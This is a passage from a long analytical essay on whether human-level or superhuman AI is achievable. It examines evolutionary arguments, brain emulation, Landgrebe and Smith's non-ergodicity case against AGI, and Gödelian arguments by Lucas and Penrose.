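An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example of it, but it doesn't show that people can make another. The Sun proves that a ball of gas can shine for billions of years, but people aren't going to build a second Sun, because it would take about 330,000 times the mass of the Earth.

The brain presents no such difficulty. It consists of about 1.4 kilograms of common elements, works at body temperature and runs on 20 watts. The human genome has about three billion letters, each carrying two bits, so the inherited instructions for the brain and the rest of the body fit into about 750 megabytes. Producing an educated mind also takes a living cell to read those instructions and years of experience, but both of these are ordinary too.

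Engineers do not know how to arrange the materials. Unlike the text of a burnt letter, which is lost for good, the arrangement can still be studied in billions of working brains, and evolution found it without understanding anything.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has warned against assuming that what people can imagine will happen. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of objections and replies, quotes his list of futures that never arrived, which includes domed cities, commuting by jet pack and nuclear-powered cars. These are good examples of failed forecasts but less useful as examples of things people cannot do, because jet packs exist, and most of the rest never arrived because of cost, danger and lack of demand.

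### Were our ancestors lucky?

Evolution found human-level intelligence by blind search, which may suggest that it is easy to find. The most serious objection to this inference is an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that every evolved civilisation will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it succeeded on only one in 10^1,000 planets with life, because the other planets have nobody to observe the failure.

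Suppose that a million planets have life, and take two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first:

- **Common:** intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 10, giving 100,000 civilisations.
- **Rare:** intelligence evolves on 1 planet in 100,000, giving 10 civilisations.

If Earth were a planet picked at random, finding intelligent life here would favour Common by 10,000 to 1 (0.1 to 0.00001). But people could only have found themselves on a planet with intelligent life.

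One way to account for this is the self-sampling assumption, under which observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers. On both hypotheses, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so the observation that it evolved on ours has a probability of 1 and the odds stay even.

Under the self-indication assumption, one's own existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. If all civilisations are the same size, this favours Common by 100,000 to 10, which brings the odds back to 10,000 to 1.

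Philosophers haven't settled which approach is right. The second makes the evolution argument look strong, but perhaps too easily, because the factor of 10^1,000 outweighs any evidence a scientist could collect. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone who uses this approach should bet ten billion dollars to win a cent against extreme rarity, even with evidence favouring extreme rarity by a trillion trillion to one.

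Under the self-sampling assumption, the answer depends more on biological evidence. Observer selection guarantees that one line of descent led to observers, but not that any other line produced clever animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

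Splitting Rare into two versions shows what this evidence can do. One version puts the barrier before animals like octopuses, and the other puts it after them. The chances in the third column are invented.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of clever animals in a distant line | Probability after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 50% | 90% | 66% |
| Rare, with an early barrier | 25% | 1% | 0.4% |
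| Rare, with a late barrier | 25% | 90% | 33% |

Octopuses and crows make the early barrier very unlikely and the late one slightly more likely. In a set of slides, Shulman adds that the worm's nervous system may itself have been the lucky find, because it was unusually easy to build on. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved in many separate lines but always used proteins that the common ancestor already had. An octopus's kind of intelligence also may not scale up, just as a chess program can't become a scientist. No other species has reached the human level, though people may have prevented that by taking over the niche.

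The timing of evolution also gives a clue to how many hard steps it involved. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. On the rare planets where n hard steps all happen in time, they fall roughly like n random points within that period, so the chance that all of them fall within the first fraction x of it is about x^n. People appeared after about 4.4 billion of Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years, so x is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, the chance of finishing so early is 0.8^7, or 21 per cent, as the economist Robin Hanson calculated. With a hundred, it is about 2 in 10 billion.

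So the evolution of human intelligence probably didn't require hundreds of lucky events. The same model allows for one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees six million years ago, but leaves little room for two. Even one hard step could have made human intelligence very unlikely to evolve, because the model doesn't limit how improbable a single step can be.

The physicist Brandon Carter used timing to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution usually needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection to how long a planet stays habitable, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If evolution usually needed much less time, we would expect to have appeared earlier. If it usually needs far more, intelligence will evolve on only a few planets, and always while they are still habitable, as happened on Earth.

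Even if evolution was not especially lucky, repeating it on a computer would be very expensive. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in all living animals at about 10^25. At 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, running a billion years of evolution in one year would take

> 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^9 = 10^37 operations per second.

When Shulman and Bostrom wrote, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second. Computing power was growing tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century at that rate would multiply it by only 10^15, short of the 10^21 needed to rerun evolution. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by not evolving immune systems or digestion, but Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether the reduction would be a factor of 10^5 or 10^25.

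In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers relied mainly on emulation and gave the evolution argument a secondary role. That is reasonable, because even if evolution found the brain's design by luck, that wouldn't make the design hard to copy.

### Copying a brain

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines emulation more strictly than Chalmers does. An emulation must produce the same behaviour as the brain through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate their style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of its writer's brain.

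In 1950, Alan Turing described a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It answered any sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to work out the program from its replies. Trying all 10^16 numbers would take more than 600 million years. Turing was defending the idea of thinking machines, and he used the example to argue that failing to find the laws behind someone's behaviour, even after a thousand years, doesn't show that there are none. The example does count against trying to reconstruct a mind from its outputs. But someone who could read the computer's memory would have the program at once, and emulation attempts something similar with the brain.

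Researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. The map doesn't show how strongly or how quickly each connection acts, so researchers also record neurons in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues give most of these figures.

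| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten maps | About half |
| Fruit fly | About 166,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimetre | A tiny sample, in patients |

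In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of a fly's whole brain and nerve cord, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* covers another map, published that September. In the human sample, by contrast, people had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

Emulating a brain takes more than a map of its wiring. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a fly's connectome into a working model by giving every neuron the same properties and basing the strength of each connection on its number of synapses. The model correctly predicted some of the circuits that flies use for feeding and grooming. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected such a model to a simulated body, but The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit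 fly* notes that the company had not released that part of the work.

After the September map came out, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The Beat Saber fly had learned a single track and barely used what it saw. In some other demonstrations, most of the performance came from a flexible learning program. Mineault writes that getting an intact connectome to run the whole loop from sensation to movement is still a research problem.

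The roundworm gives sceptics their strongest evidence. Biologists published its wiring in 1986, but forty years later models of the worm reproduce only basic behaviours, so wiring alone isn't enough. Recordings of neural activity don't solve this by themselves, because many different settings of a model can fit the same activity. Turing's problem therefore also arises at the level of neurons. Researchers can learn more by switching particular neurons on or off and watching how the others respond, which works in a worm but would be extremely difficult across a whole mammal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine what it does, and then apply those rules to bigger brains.

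If structure and molecules turned out not to determine function, that plan would fail. This is the most plausible permanent obstacle to emulation. But a living neuron's behaviour depends on something physical inside or around it, so anyone who calls the obstacle permanent would have to argue that no instrument will ever measure it. The slow progress so far is weak evidence of that, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

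The other obstacles are mostly about scale, and they are shrinking. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that checking a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, on top of the imaging. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that newer methods could produce the whole connectome, including imaging, for about $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost about $120 billion, and probably more because human neurons are larger. The images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, though the best compression so far could shrink them to roughly 16 to 22 exabytes.

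Running the model may be the easier part. Zanichelli and colleagues allow 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per mouse neuron. At the same rate, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 of the AI processors they use for comparison. The number of processors needed may be considerably higher, because human neurons have more connections than mouse neurons and moving signals between processors is a bottleneck, but it would have to be enormously higher to put emulation out of reach forever.

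Igor Aleksander, one of Chalmers's commentators, argued that designing a mind greater than our own requires complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replied that people could copy a brain by brute force without understanding it, and study the copy afterwards. Another commentator, Arkady Plotnitsky, thought the brain might be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers answered with a deliberately slow timetable that allows until the end of this century to simulate cells and their connections, another century for whatever remains inside the cells, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He says these are guesses, but someone who thinks them far too optimistic could multiply them by ten and still accept premise B.

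### Faster, copied and altered minds

An emulated human brain would have human-level intelligence, but premise B requires more than that. The easiest change would be to run the emulation faster. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so for him a faster emulation isn't automatically AI+. But he also imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and he thinks it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs.

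Whether a faster emulation would have superhuman general intelligence depends on whose brain it copies. An ordinary person who would never have thought of general relativity might not think of it in a thousand years, so an emulation of a brilliant scientist is a better candidate. At 1,000 times normal speed, it could do ten years of study in less than four days, and could study a hundred fields that thoroughly in a year. It might not remember them all, since its memory would be no larger than a person's. But in any field it had recently studied, it would beat the best humans at almost any task with a time limit.

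Copying a mind would solve the memory problem because each field could have its own copy, though the copies might count as greater than human only as a team. Deutsch has written that AI would not be something new because billions of human minds already exist. That is fair if the copies are of average people at normal speed, but ten thousand copies of the best living neuroscientist, each doing a year's work in a morning, would be new.

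Researchers could also try to improve an emulation by adding neurons to its cortex or changing how quickly its connections learn, and restore a backup if the result was worse. They can't do that with a living volunteer. Birth and food supply limit the size of a living brain, but they wouldn't limit the size of an emulated one.

To keep the unreachable-technology claim after a successful emulation, a defender would have to say that every such change fails, and that better minds differ so much from ours in design that no series of improvements leads to them. Chalmers adds that designers can go straight to a very different design without passing through the ones in between. Both approaches could conceivably fail forever, but nothing known about brains suggests that they will. A defender would do better to argue that nobody will ever build a working emulation.

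## The argument that minds cannot be modelled mathematically

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, make the fullest case that nobody will ever build a working emulation. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons, whichever method engineers try. They don't think a machine could match even the general intelligence of a crow. The second edition (2025) keeps the core argument and adds a chapter on the status of physics. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) restate the argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world* and answer two kinds of objection, one from theory and one from the test scores of recent AI systems.

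If people can't build a machine as intelligent as a human, they can't build a more intelligent one either. The argument is about the limits of what people can find out about minds, so it supports the unreachable-technology claim and not the optimal-brain claim. It applies mainly to machines. Breeders transformed maize and hens without a mathematical model of either, so a lack of models wouldn't by itself rule out Vinge's biological route.

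### From complex systems to "no AGI"

With the wording simplified, the 2026 version has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings.
2. Complex systems behave non-ergodically.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
4. Computers run only mathematical models.
5. So no computer can have human-level intelligence.

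Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. They call a system whose behaviour equations can capture, such as a pendulum clock, a logic system, even if it has many parts. Complex systems resist description by equations. The philosopher Jonathan Simon goes through the book's seven marks of complexity in his review (Simon, 2023). They include a supply of energy that keeps the system from settling down, changes in its parts and their roles, a shifting boundary with its surroundings, and tiny initial differences that can grow into large ones. The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems.

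The book defines a model as adequate if its errors make no difference to the purpose it has to serve (quoted in Simon 2024, *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*). By this definition, an adequate model can be imperfect, and Premise 3 means that no model of a brain will ever be good enough to build a mind from.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who hold that everything in the brain obeys the laws of physics. They claim that nobody will ever obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions needed to model it. They explicitly don't claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, which separates their position from Gödelian arguments that human minds do something no program can do.

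### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

An ergodic process is one in which the average over time along one history equals the average over all possible histories. Rolling a fair die is ergodic. One person who rolls it a million times gets an average of about 3.5, and so do a million people who each roll it once. For a quantity X that changes over time, the condition is

> the limit, as T → ∞, of (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X],

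where E[X] is the average over all possible histories. A process is non-ergodic with respect to X if the long-run average along a single history doesn't exist, or differs from E[X] in a way that chance can't be expected to iron out.

Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

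> ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so average wealth across all players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who keeps going gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and the typical multiplier per round is

> √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent. Two rounds are enough to see why. A player who starts with $100 ends with $225, $90, $90 or $36, all equally likely. The average is $110.25, yet three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,000, the median player has 52 cents, and only about 14 per cent of players are ahead. A few enormous fortunes hold up the average.

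The link to AI is through training. A neural network learns by reducing its average error on n examples,

> (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where f(xᵢ) is the network's answer, yᵢ is the right one and ℓ is the penalty for the difference. A low average is a reliable guide to later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never provide such a distribution. Whatever sample the developers collect, the future will differ from it, and good results in training guarantee nothing.

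The step from non-ergodicity to this conclusion has several gaps. First, the gamble is non-ergodic and easy to model, as the calculation above shows. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains how to handle processes like it. Wealth has no stable time average, but the growth rate of its logarithm does, and with probability one that rate settles at its expected value. Here the value is (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6)/2, or about −0.053 per round. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this and answer that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. That may be true, but then the difficulty comes from the other features of those systems, and premise 2 supports the conclusion much less than it seems to.

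A process can also be non-ergodic and easy to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and tosses it forever. The average over all histories is 50 per cent heads, but each single history settles at either 90 or 10 per cent, so the process is non-ergodic. Yet after nine heads and one tail, the odds are 43 million to one that it is the first coin, and a simple program can predict later tosses as well as anyone could.

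Shifting distributions are a more serious problem, but the statistics of a process can change while the rule behind it stays fixed. A warming climate changes how often each temperature occurs, but air still obeys the same equations. A learner that has picked up the rule can handle cases missing from its examples, though one that has picked up only the frequencies may fail. Premise 3 requires that every learner will fail, which the absence of a guarantee doesn't establish.

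### Universal approximation and simulated physics

Critics of the impossibility argument often appeal to a theorem about neural networks. The universal approximation theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer,

> g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b),

where training can adjust the numbers in A, b and C, and σ is a fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, some network of this form stays within that margin of f everywhere on the set. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, a large enough network can therefore represent it.

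Landgrebe and Smith point out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the right numbers. They add that it applies to fixed functions on bounded domains, whereas the world keeps producing new kinds of situation, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. They are right about training. A suitable network may exist that nobody can find, so the theorem doesn't establish premise B.

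Their other two replies are weaker. A function's input can include everything that has happened so far, so one fixed function can answer the same question differently on Monday and on Tuesday. A camera produces a bounded range of numbers however strange the scene. Simon thinks Landgrebe and Smith treat the theorem as a limitation when it is an achievement, because it gives one simple kind of machine a very general toolkit.

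A second reply draws on physics. According to the original Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute any function that a person could work out by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed a physical counterpart, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, under which a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers can't do this for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could.

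The brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to

> U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

where the Hamiltonian, H, encodes the energies and interactions of its parts. By the principle, a quantum computer could follow that evolution as closely as anyone liked, so nothing in physics seems to prevent a simulated brain.

Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. First, they call the principle a conjecture about physics and say that physics has good models only of artificial or highly idealised settings. Second, they say that using the equation would require the Hamiltonian and starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy, and that nobody could measure all of this. Third, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory and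 would not predict an open environment.

That last objection does not rule out human-level machine intelligence. An exact simulation of Einstein's brain, with a suitable body or keyboard, would predict the world at least as well as Einstein did, and human-level intelligence requires no better prediction than that.

The objection about measurement is sound but limited. Nobody will record the state of every particle in a head, but an emulation can use a coarser description, and the figure of 10²⁶ particles doesn't determine how coarse it can be. Landgrebe and Smith are right that a brain could be simulable in principle even if nobody can get the model in practice. They still have to show that engineers need a model of the brain at all.

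### Is copying the brain the only way?

The conclusion doesn't follow from the four premises alone. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, though it isn't a model of anyone's brain. The first edition of the book fills the gap with a further premise, that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's university, makes this premise one of his main targets. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes emulation from simulation, which only has to produce the same results as the original, by any method. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and produce the same list. Rapaport thinks many AI researchers, perhaps most, are aiming for simulation. Their machines don't have to match any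 particular person, because human abilities vary and a machine only has to fall within the human range.

He compares the argument to saying that the only way to reach the Moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977 that we still don't understand feathers, but we can fly.

Rapaport is less fair when he says that Landgrebe and Smith demand a perfect model, since their definition of adequacy allows for errors that don't matter. But that definition makes their task harder. If an adequate model is one that is good enough for its purpose, and the purpose is to perform as well as people do, then they have to show that no approximation can reach that standard. It isn't enough to show that a model can't capture every cell and molecule. Turbulence is one of their favourite examples, and engineers can design airliners to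 fly through it without a complete mathematical account of it.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from using the word "model" in two senses. Premise 4 is true if a model is any mathematical procedure, since every program is one. Premise 3 is about models *of* a complex system, and a program can be a mathematical procedure without being a model of such a system. Landgrebe and Smith accept that AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, outperforms people, and nobody modelled a champion's brain to build it. They attribute its success to the game's fixed rules and confined setting. That explanation is reasonable, but it shifts the argument from brains to whether a program can cope with a world that has no fixed rules.

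People also build things that they can't model. Rapaport notes that the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, both of which engineers make. *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds the internet and the global economy. Evolution produced brains without using a model at all. Neural network developers are somewhere in between. They specify a measure of error and a procedure for reducing it, and the procedure sets billions of numbers that nobody could have chosen by hand.

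Landgrebe and Smith reasonably count the trained network as an "implicit" model, but this means that people can obtain models they could never have written. A commenter on *Considering Counterarguments on the Singularity* thinks the impossibility claim still holds, because it really means that no set of training data could represent human intelligence. This is probably the best reading of the claim, which then depends on how brains manage without such data.

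The book also argues that computers are the wrong kind of thing for intelligence, because a chip is a logic system and so whatever runs on it is a process of a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses a model with what it represents. In the Game of Life, squares on a grid switch on or off by a simple rule about their neighbours, yet the resulting behaviour is complex, and often the only way to learn what a pattern will do is to run it.

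In his review, Simon finds several of the seven marks in neural networks too. Training adjusts a network step by step in whichever direction reduces its error, and often gets stuck in a state that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. The final state depends on the starting state, so training is non-ergodic. Engineers can still train networks, so non-ergodic processes are not all beyond their reach.

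### Predicting a brain and matching its abilities

According to the book, an emulation must rest on a model that predicts the system's behaviour. Prediction is hard in a chaotic system. If errors double at every step, then after about 33 steps an initial error of one part in ten billion is as large as the quantity being predicted. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to predict what a given person will say a week in advance.

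But an artificial mind doesn't have to say what that person would have said. Simon compares this to modelling hurricanes. Forecasters can't predict weeks ahead which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build model hurricanes that form, move and die away as hurricanes generally do. Likewise, a model brain might start to behave differently from the brain it was based on within minutes and still be just as intelligent. Two exact copies of a living person in slightly different rooms would also start to behave differently, and both would still be intelligent.

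Simon uses music as an example of a copy that is noticeably different in kind from the original. The SP-1200, a sampling drum machine of the 1980s, couldn't reproduce all of a human drummer's small variations in timing, but musicians made records with it, and those records were still music. A sceptic would have to show that the missing variations were what made drumming musical. Landgrebe and Smith would likewise have to show that what a computer leaves out is what makes people intelligent.

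This matters most to people who hope to survive as uploads, who may care a great deal about exact resemblance, but Premise B only requires ability. Simon also doubts that the healthy brain is as chaotic as the argument assumes, though he grants that assumption for the sake of argument. Some researchers think the brain operates near the edge of chaos rather than in it.

### How do brains manage?

People live among complex systems and do reasonably well. Landgrebe and Smith agree, and make this central to their view. They hold that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

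That is a problem for the argument about training data. A brain is a finite physical system with finite experience, and it has no sample of the future either. If the lack of a representative sample ruled out good responses to new situations, people couldn't produce them. If brains can respond well without such a sample, Landgrebe and Smith need a reason why no machine could do the same. They could say that only a complex system can, but that is what they set out to prove, and they don't identify the step that a brain can take and a computer can't.

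It is also doubtful that brains come to new situations unprepared. A newborn's brain is the result of hundreds of millions of years of selection, and an adult adds decades of practice. Someone who has never seen a particular kind of door usually gets through it because they know about handles, hinges and pushing.

Simon poses a dilemma about the word "cope". If coping with a complex system means doing as well as someone with an adequate model of it, people don't cope. They can't predict whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. If it means getting by imperfectly, people do cope, but simple rules and rough estimates are enough for that, and computers can use both. Computer models are the best means anyone has of coping with hurricanes.

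Acting well often requires much less accuracy than predicting well, as his own example of packing suntan lotion and an umbrella illustrates. If carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10, carrying it is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 10 per cent. One person who thinks rain is 30 per cent likely and another who thinks it is 80 per cent likely will both take the umbrella, though at most one of them has the probability right.

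When more precision is needed, approximation sometimes provides it. The equations for several bodies moving under gravity have no general exact solution, and the motion can be chaotic. NASA still steered its DART spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres across and 7 million miles away. Simon accepts that an asteroid's path is far easier to model than a market or a brain. But the case shows that a system can be modelled adequately without an exact solution, and that engineers find out whether it can by trying.

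### What kind of "cannot"?

Landgrebe and Smith say AGI is impossible in the mathematical sense, meaning that no improvement in data, hardware or brains would let anyone find a solution. They compare AGI to a perpetual-motion machine, but human brains show that the laws of physics allow human-level intelligence.

Mathematicians prove this kind of impossibility, usually by showing that a solution would contradict itself. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, only a long and often well-informed survey of existing methods, each of which falls short. The survey supports the claim that nobody now knows how to model a complex system fully, but it doesn't show that nobody ever could. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection, arguing that success would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought such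 an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and adds that hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined the calculus.

By 2026, Landgrebe and Smith's wording is closer to a judgement about people. They write that they "do not think that the human mind is capable of creating" mathematics that captures complex systems as a whole, even with the help of optimisation algorithms. They may turn out to be right, but this is a forecast about the limits of human ingenuity, and it needs a track record to support it.

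Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI is impossible because there can be no mathematical models of the behaviour found in human dialogue. In their book, they said it was impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. A year after the book appeared, Rapaport thought that ChatGPT arguably did so, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith describe language models as partial models and give mostly correct syntax as an example of what they capture, but a program that keeps to the subject through a long conversation has captured more than syntax.

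The same paper devotes several pages to the test scores that people cite as evidence of progress towards AGI. OpenAI, for example, audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Several companies' models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leaked answers make a model look better than it is, while tests that reject correct programs make it look worse.

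Landgrebe and Smith rightly say that bad benchmarks don't vindicate their thesis, because the thesis is that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and the faults are in particular tests. A score that overstates an ability doesn't show that the ability is absent. Landgrebe and Smith do expect better tests to support their thesis, and predict that machines will fail on material that wasn't in their training data.

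## Arguments from uncomputability and intractability

Landgrebe and Smith prove no theorem to support their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible, but other sceptics do start from theorems. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose use results about the limits of formal proof to argue that human minds can do something no computer can. Cognitive scientists led by Iris van Rooij accept that a computer could in principle do whatever a mind does, but argue that finding the right program by learning from data would take impossibly long.

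### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, all precise enough for a computer to check. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statements of arithmetic unproved, a result known as his first incompleteness theorem.

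Gödel encoded statements and proofs as numbers, which let him write statements about proofs in the language of arithmetic. For a system F, he constructed a statement G that amounts to

> "This statement has no proof in F."

Suppose F proved G. F can check its own proofs, so it could also prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so F would be inconsistent. If F is consistent, it therefore contains no proof of G. Since G is the statement that F contains no proof of G, G is true.

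Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this to computers. A program that prints statements of arithmetic behaves like a formal system, because its instructions determine everything it can ever print. His argument runs:

1. Every machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, there is a statement G that it can't produce as true.
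3. People can see that G is true.
4. So no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas imagined a contest in which his opponent describes a machine and he replies with the Gödel sentence for that machine, so he didn't need a single statement that works against every machine.

In a retrospect, *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) recalled that he could have used Alan Turing's theorem instead, which is easier to prove and applies directly to computers. Penrose uses Turing's theorem in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Some computations never stop. For example, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and people can tell this without running it. Penrose asks whether a single procedure could capture every way mathematicians have of telling that a computation will never stop.

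Number all the computations that start from a whole number n, and call them C₁(n), C₂(n) and so on. Let A be the supposed procedure. Given q and n, it stops only if C_q(n) runs forever. Then:

1. A(n, n) depends on only one number, so it is somewhere on the list. Call it C_k(n).
2. When n = k, A(k, k) and C_k(k) are the same computation.
3. If A(k, k) stopped, C_k(k) would run forever. But they are the same computation, so this can't happen.
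4. So C_k(k) runs forever, and A never reports it.
5. People have just worked out something that A can't, so A doesn't capture all their methods.

Step 3 assumes that A never makes a mistake. Penrose therefore concludes that mathematicians don't rely on any procedure they could know to be sound, meaning one that never leads to a false result.

### Do people know that they are consistent?

Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. To outdo the machine, a person also has to know that F is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

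People have good reasons to believe that some simple systems are consistent, but a program that reproduced all of a mathematician's reasoning might be as complicated as a brain, and nobody could tell by looking at it whether it would ever contradict itself. Experts have misjudged much smaller systems. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a few logical laws, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that those laws led to a contradiction.

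Lucas answered that people can't be inconsistent machines, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement, and people don't believe that 2 + 2 = 5. But a reasoner doesn't have to draw every conclusion its beliefs imply. Most people hold some contradictory beliefs and drop one when they notice the conflict, and a programmer can write software that does the same.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, distinguished two arguments in Penrose's book and found the less famous one more interesting. In that argument, a mathematician, Maria, learns that a system F captures all her reasoning about arithmetic, and she is certain that her reasoning is sound. If she adds "I am F" to F, the enlarged system must be sound too, so its Gödel statement is true, and Maria can work this out. But the enlarged system captures everything she can work out once she knows that she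 is F, and it can't prove that statement. Penrose blames the contradiction on the assumption that Maria is F.

Chalmers attributes the contradiction to the reasoner's certainty that she is sound, meaning that she has no false beliefs. Suppose Maria is certain of this and considers the statement "Maria will never believe this statement." If she believed it, it would be false, so she concludes that she will never believe it. But that is what the statement says, so she now believes it. A mind with non-computable powers would reach the same contradiction, so the contradiction is not evidence about whether minds are computers.

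People who share Penrose's conclusion can still reject his argument for it. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible but thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view.

### Accepting new axioms

A machine can also accept G as a new axiom. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, which the machine can add too, and a programmer can tell it to continue forever. Gödel's theorem still applies, because the original axioms and all those added by a fixed rule form one larger system with its own Gödel statement. Lucas can point to that statement, and the programmer can then add it as well.

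Neither side wins this contest for good. To keep going, someone has to find new ways of describing how far the sequence has gone, and no mechanical rule produces all of them. Lucas would need a reason to think people can always find the next one. People live for a limited time and make mistakes, so it seems more likely that they too would eventually fail to find one.

### Which machines the argument excludes

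If Lucas and Penrose were right, no digital computer could reproduce every part of human mathematical ability, but Premise A doesn't require one to. A computer could fail to prove its own Gödel statement and still outperform the best mathematicians on every problem they care about. For a program with billions of parameters, the statement would be far too long for anyone to read, so people couldn't in practice see that it is true, which is the ability that is supposed to set them apart from computers.

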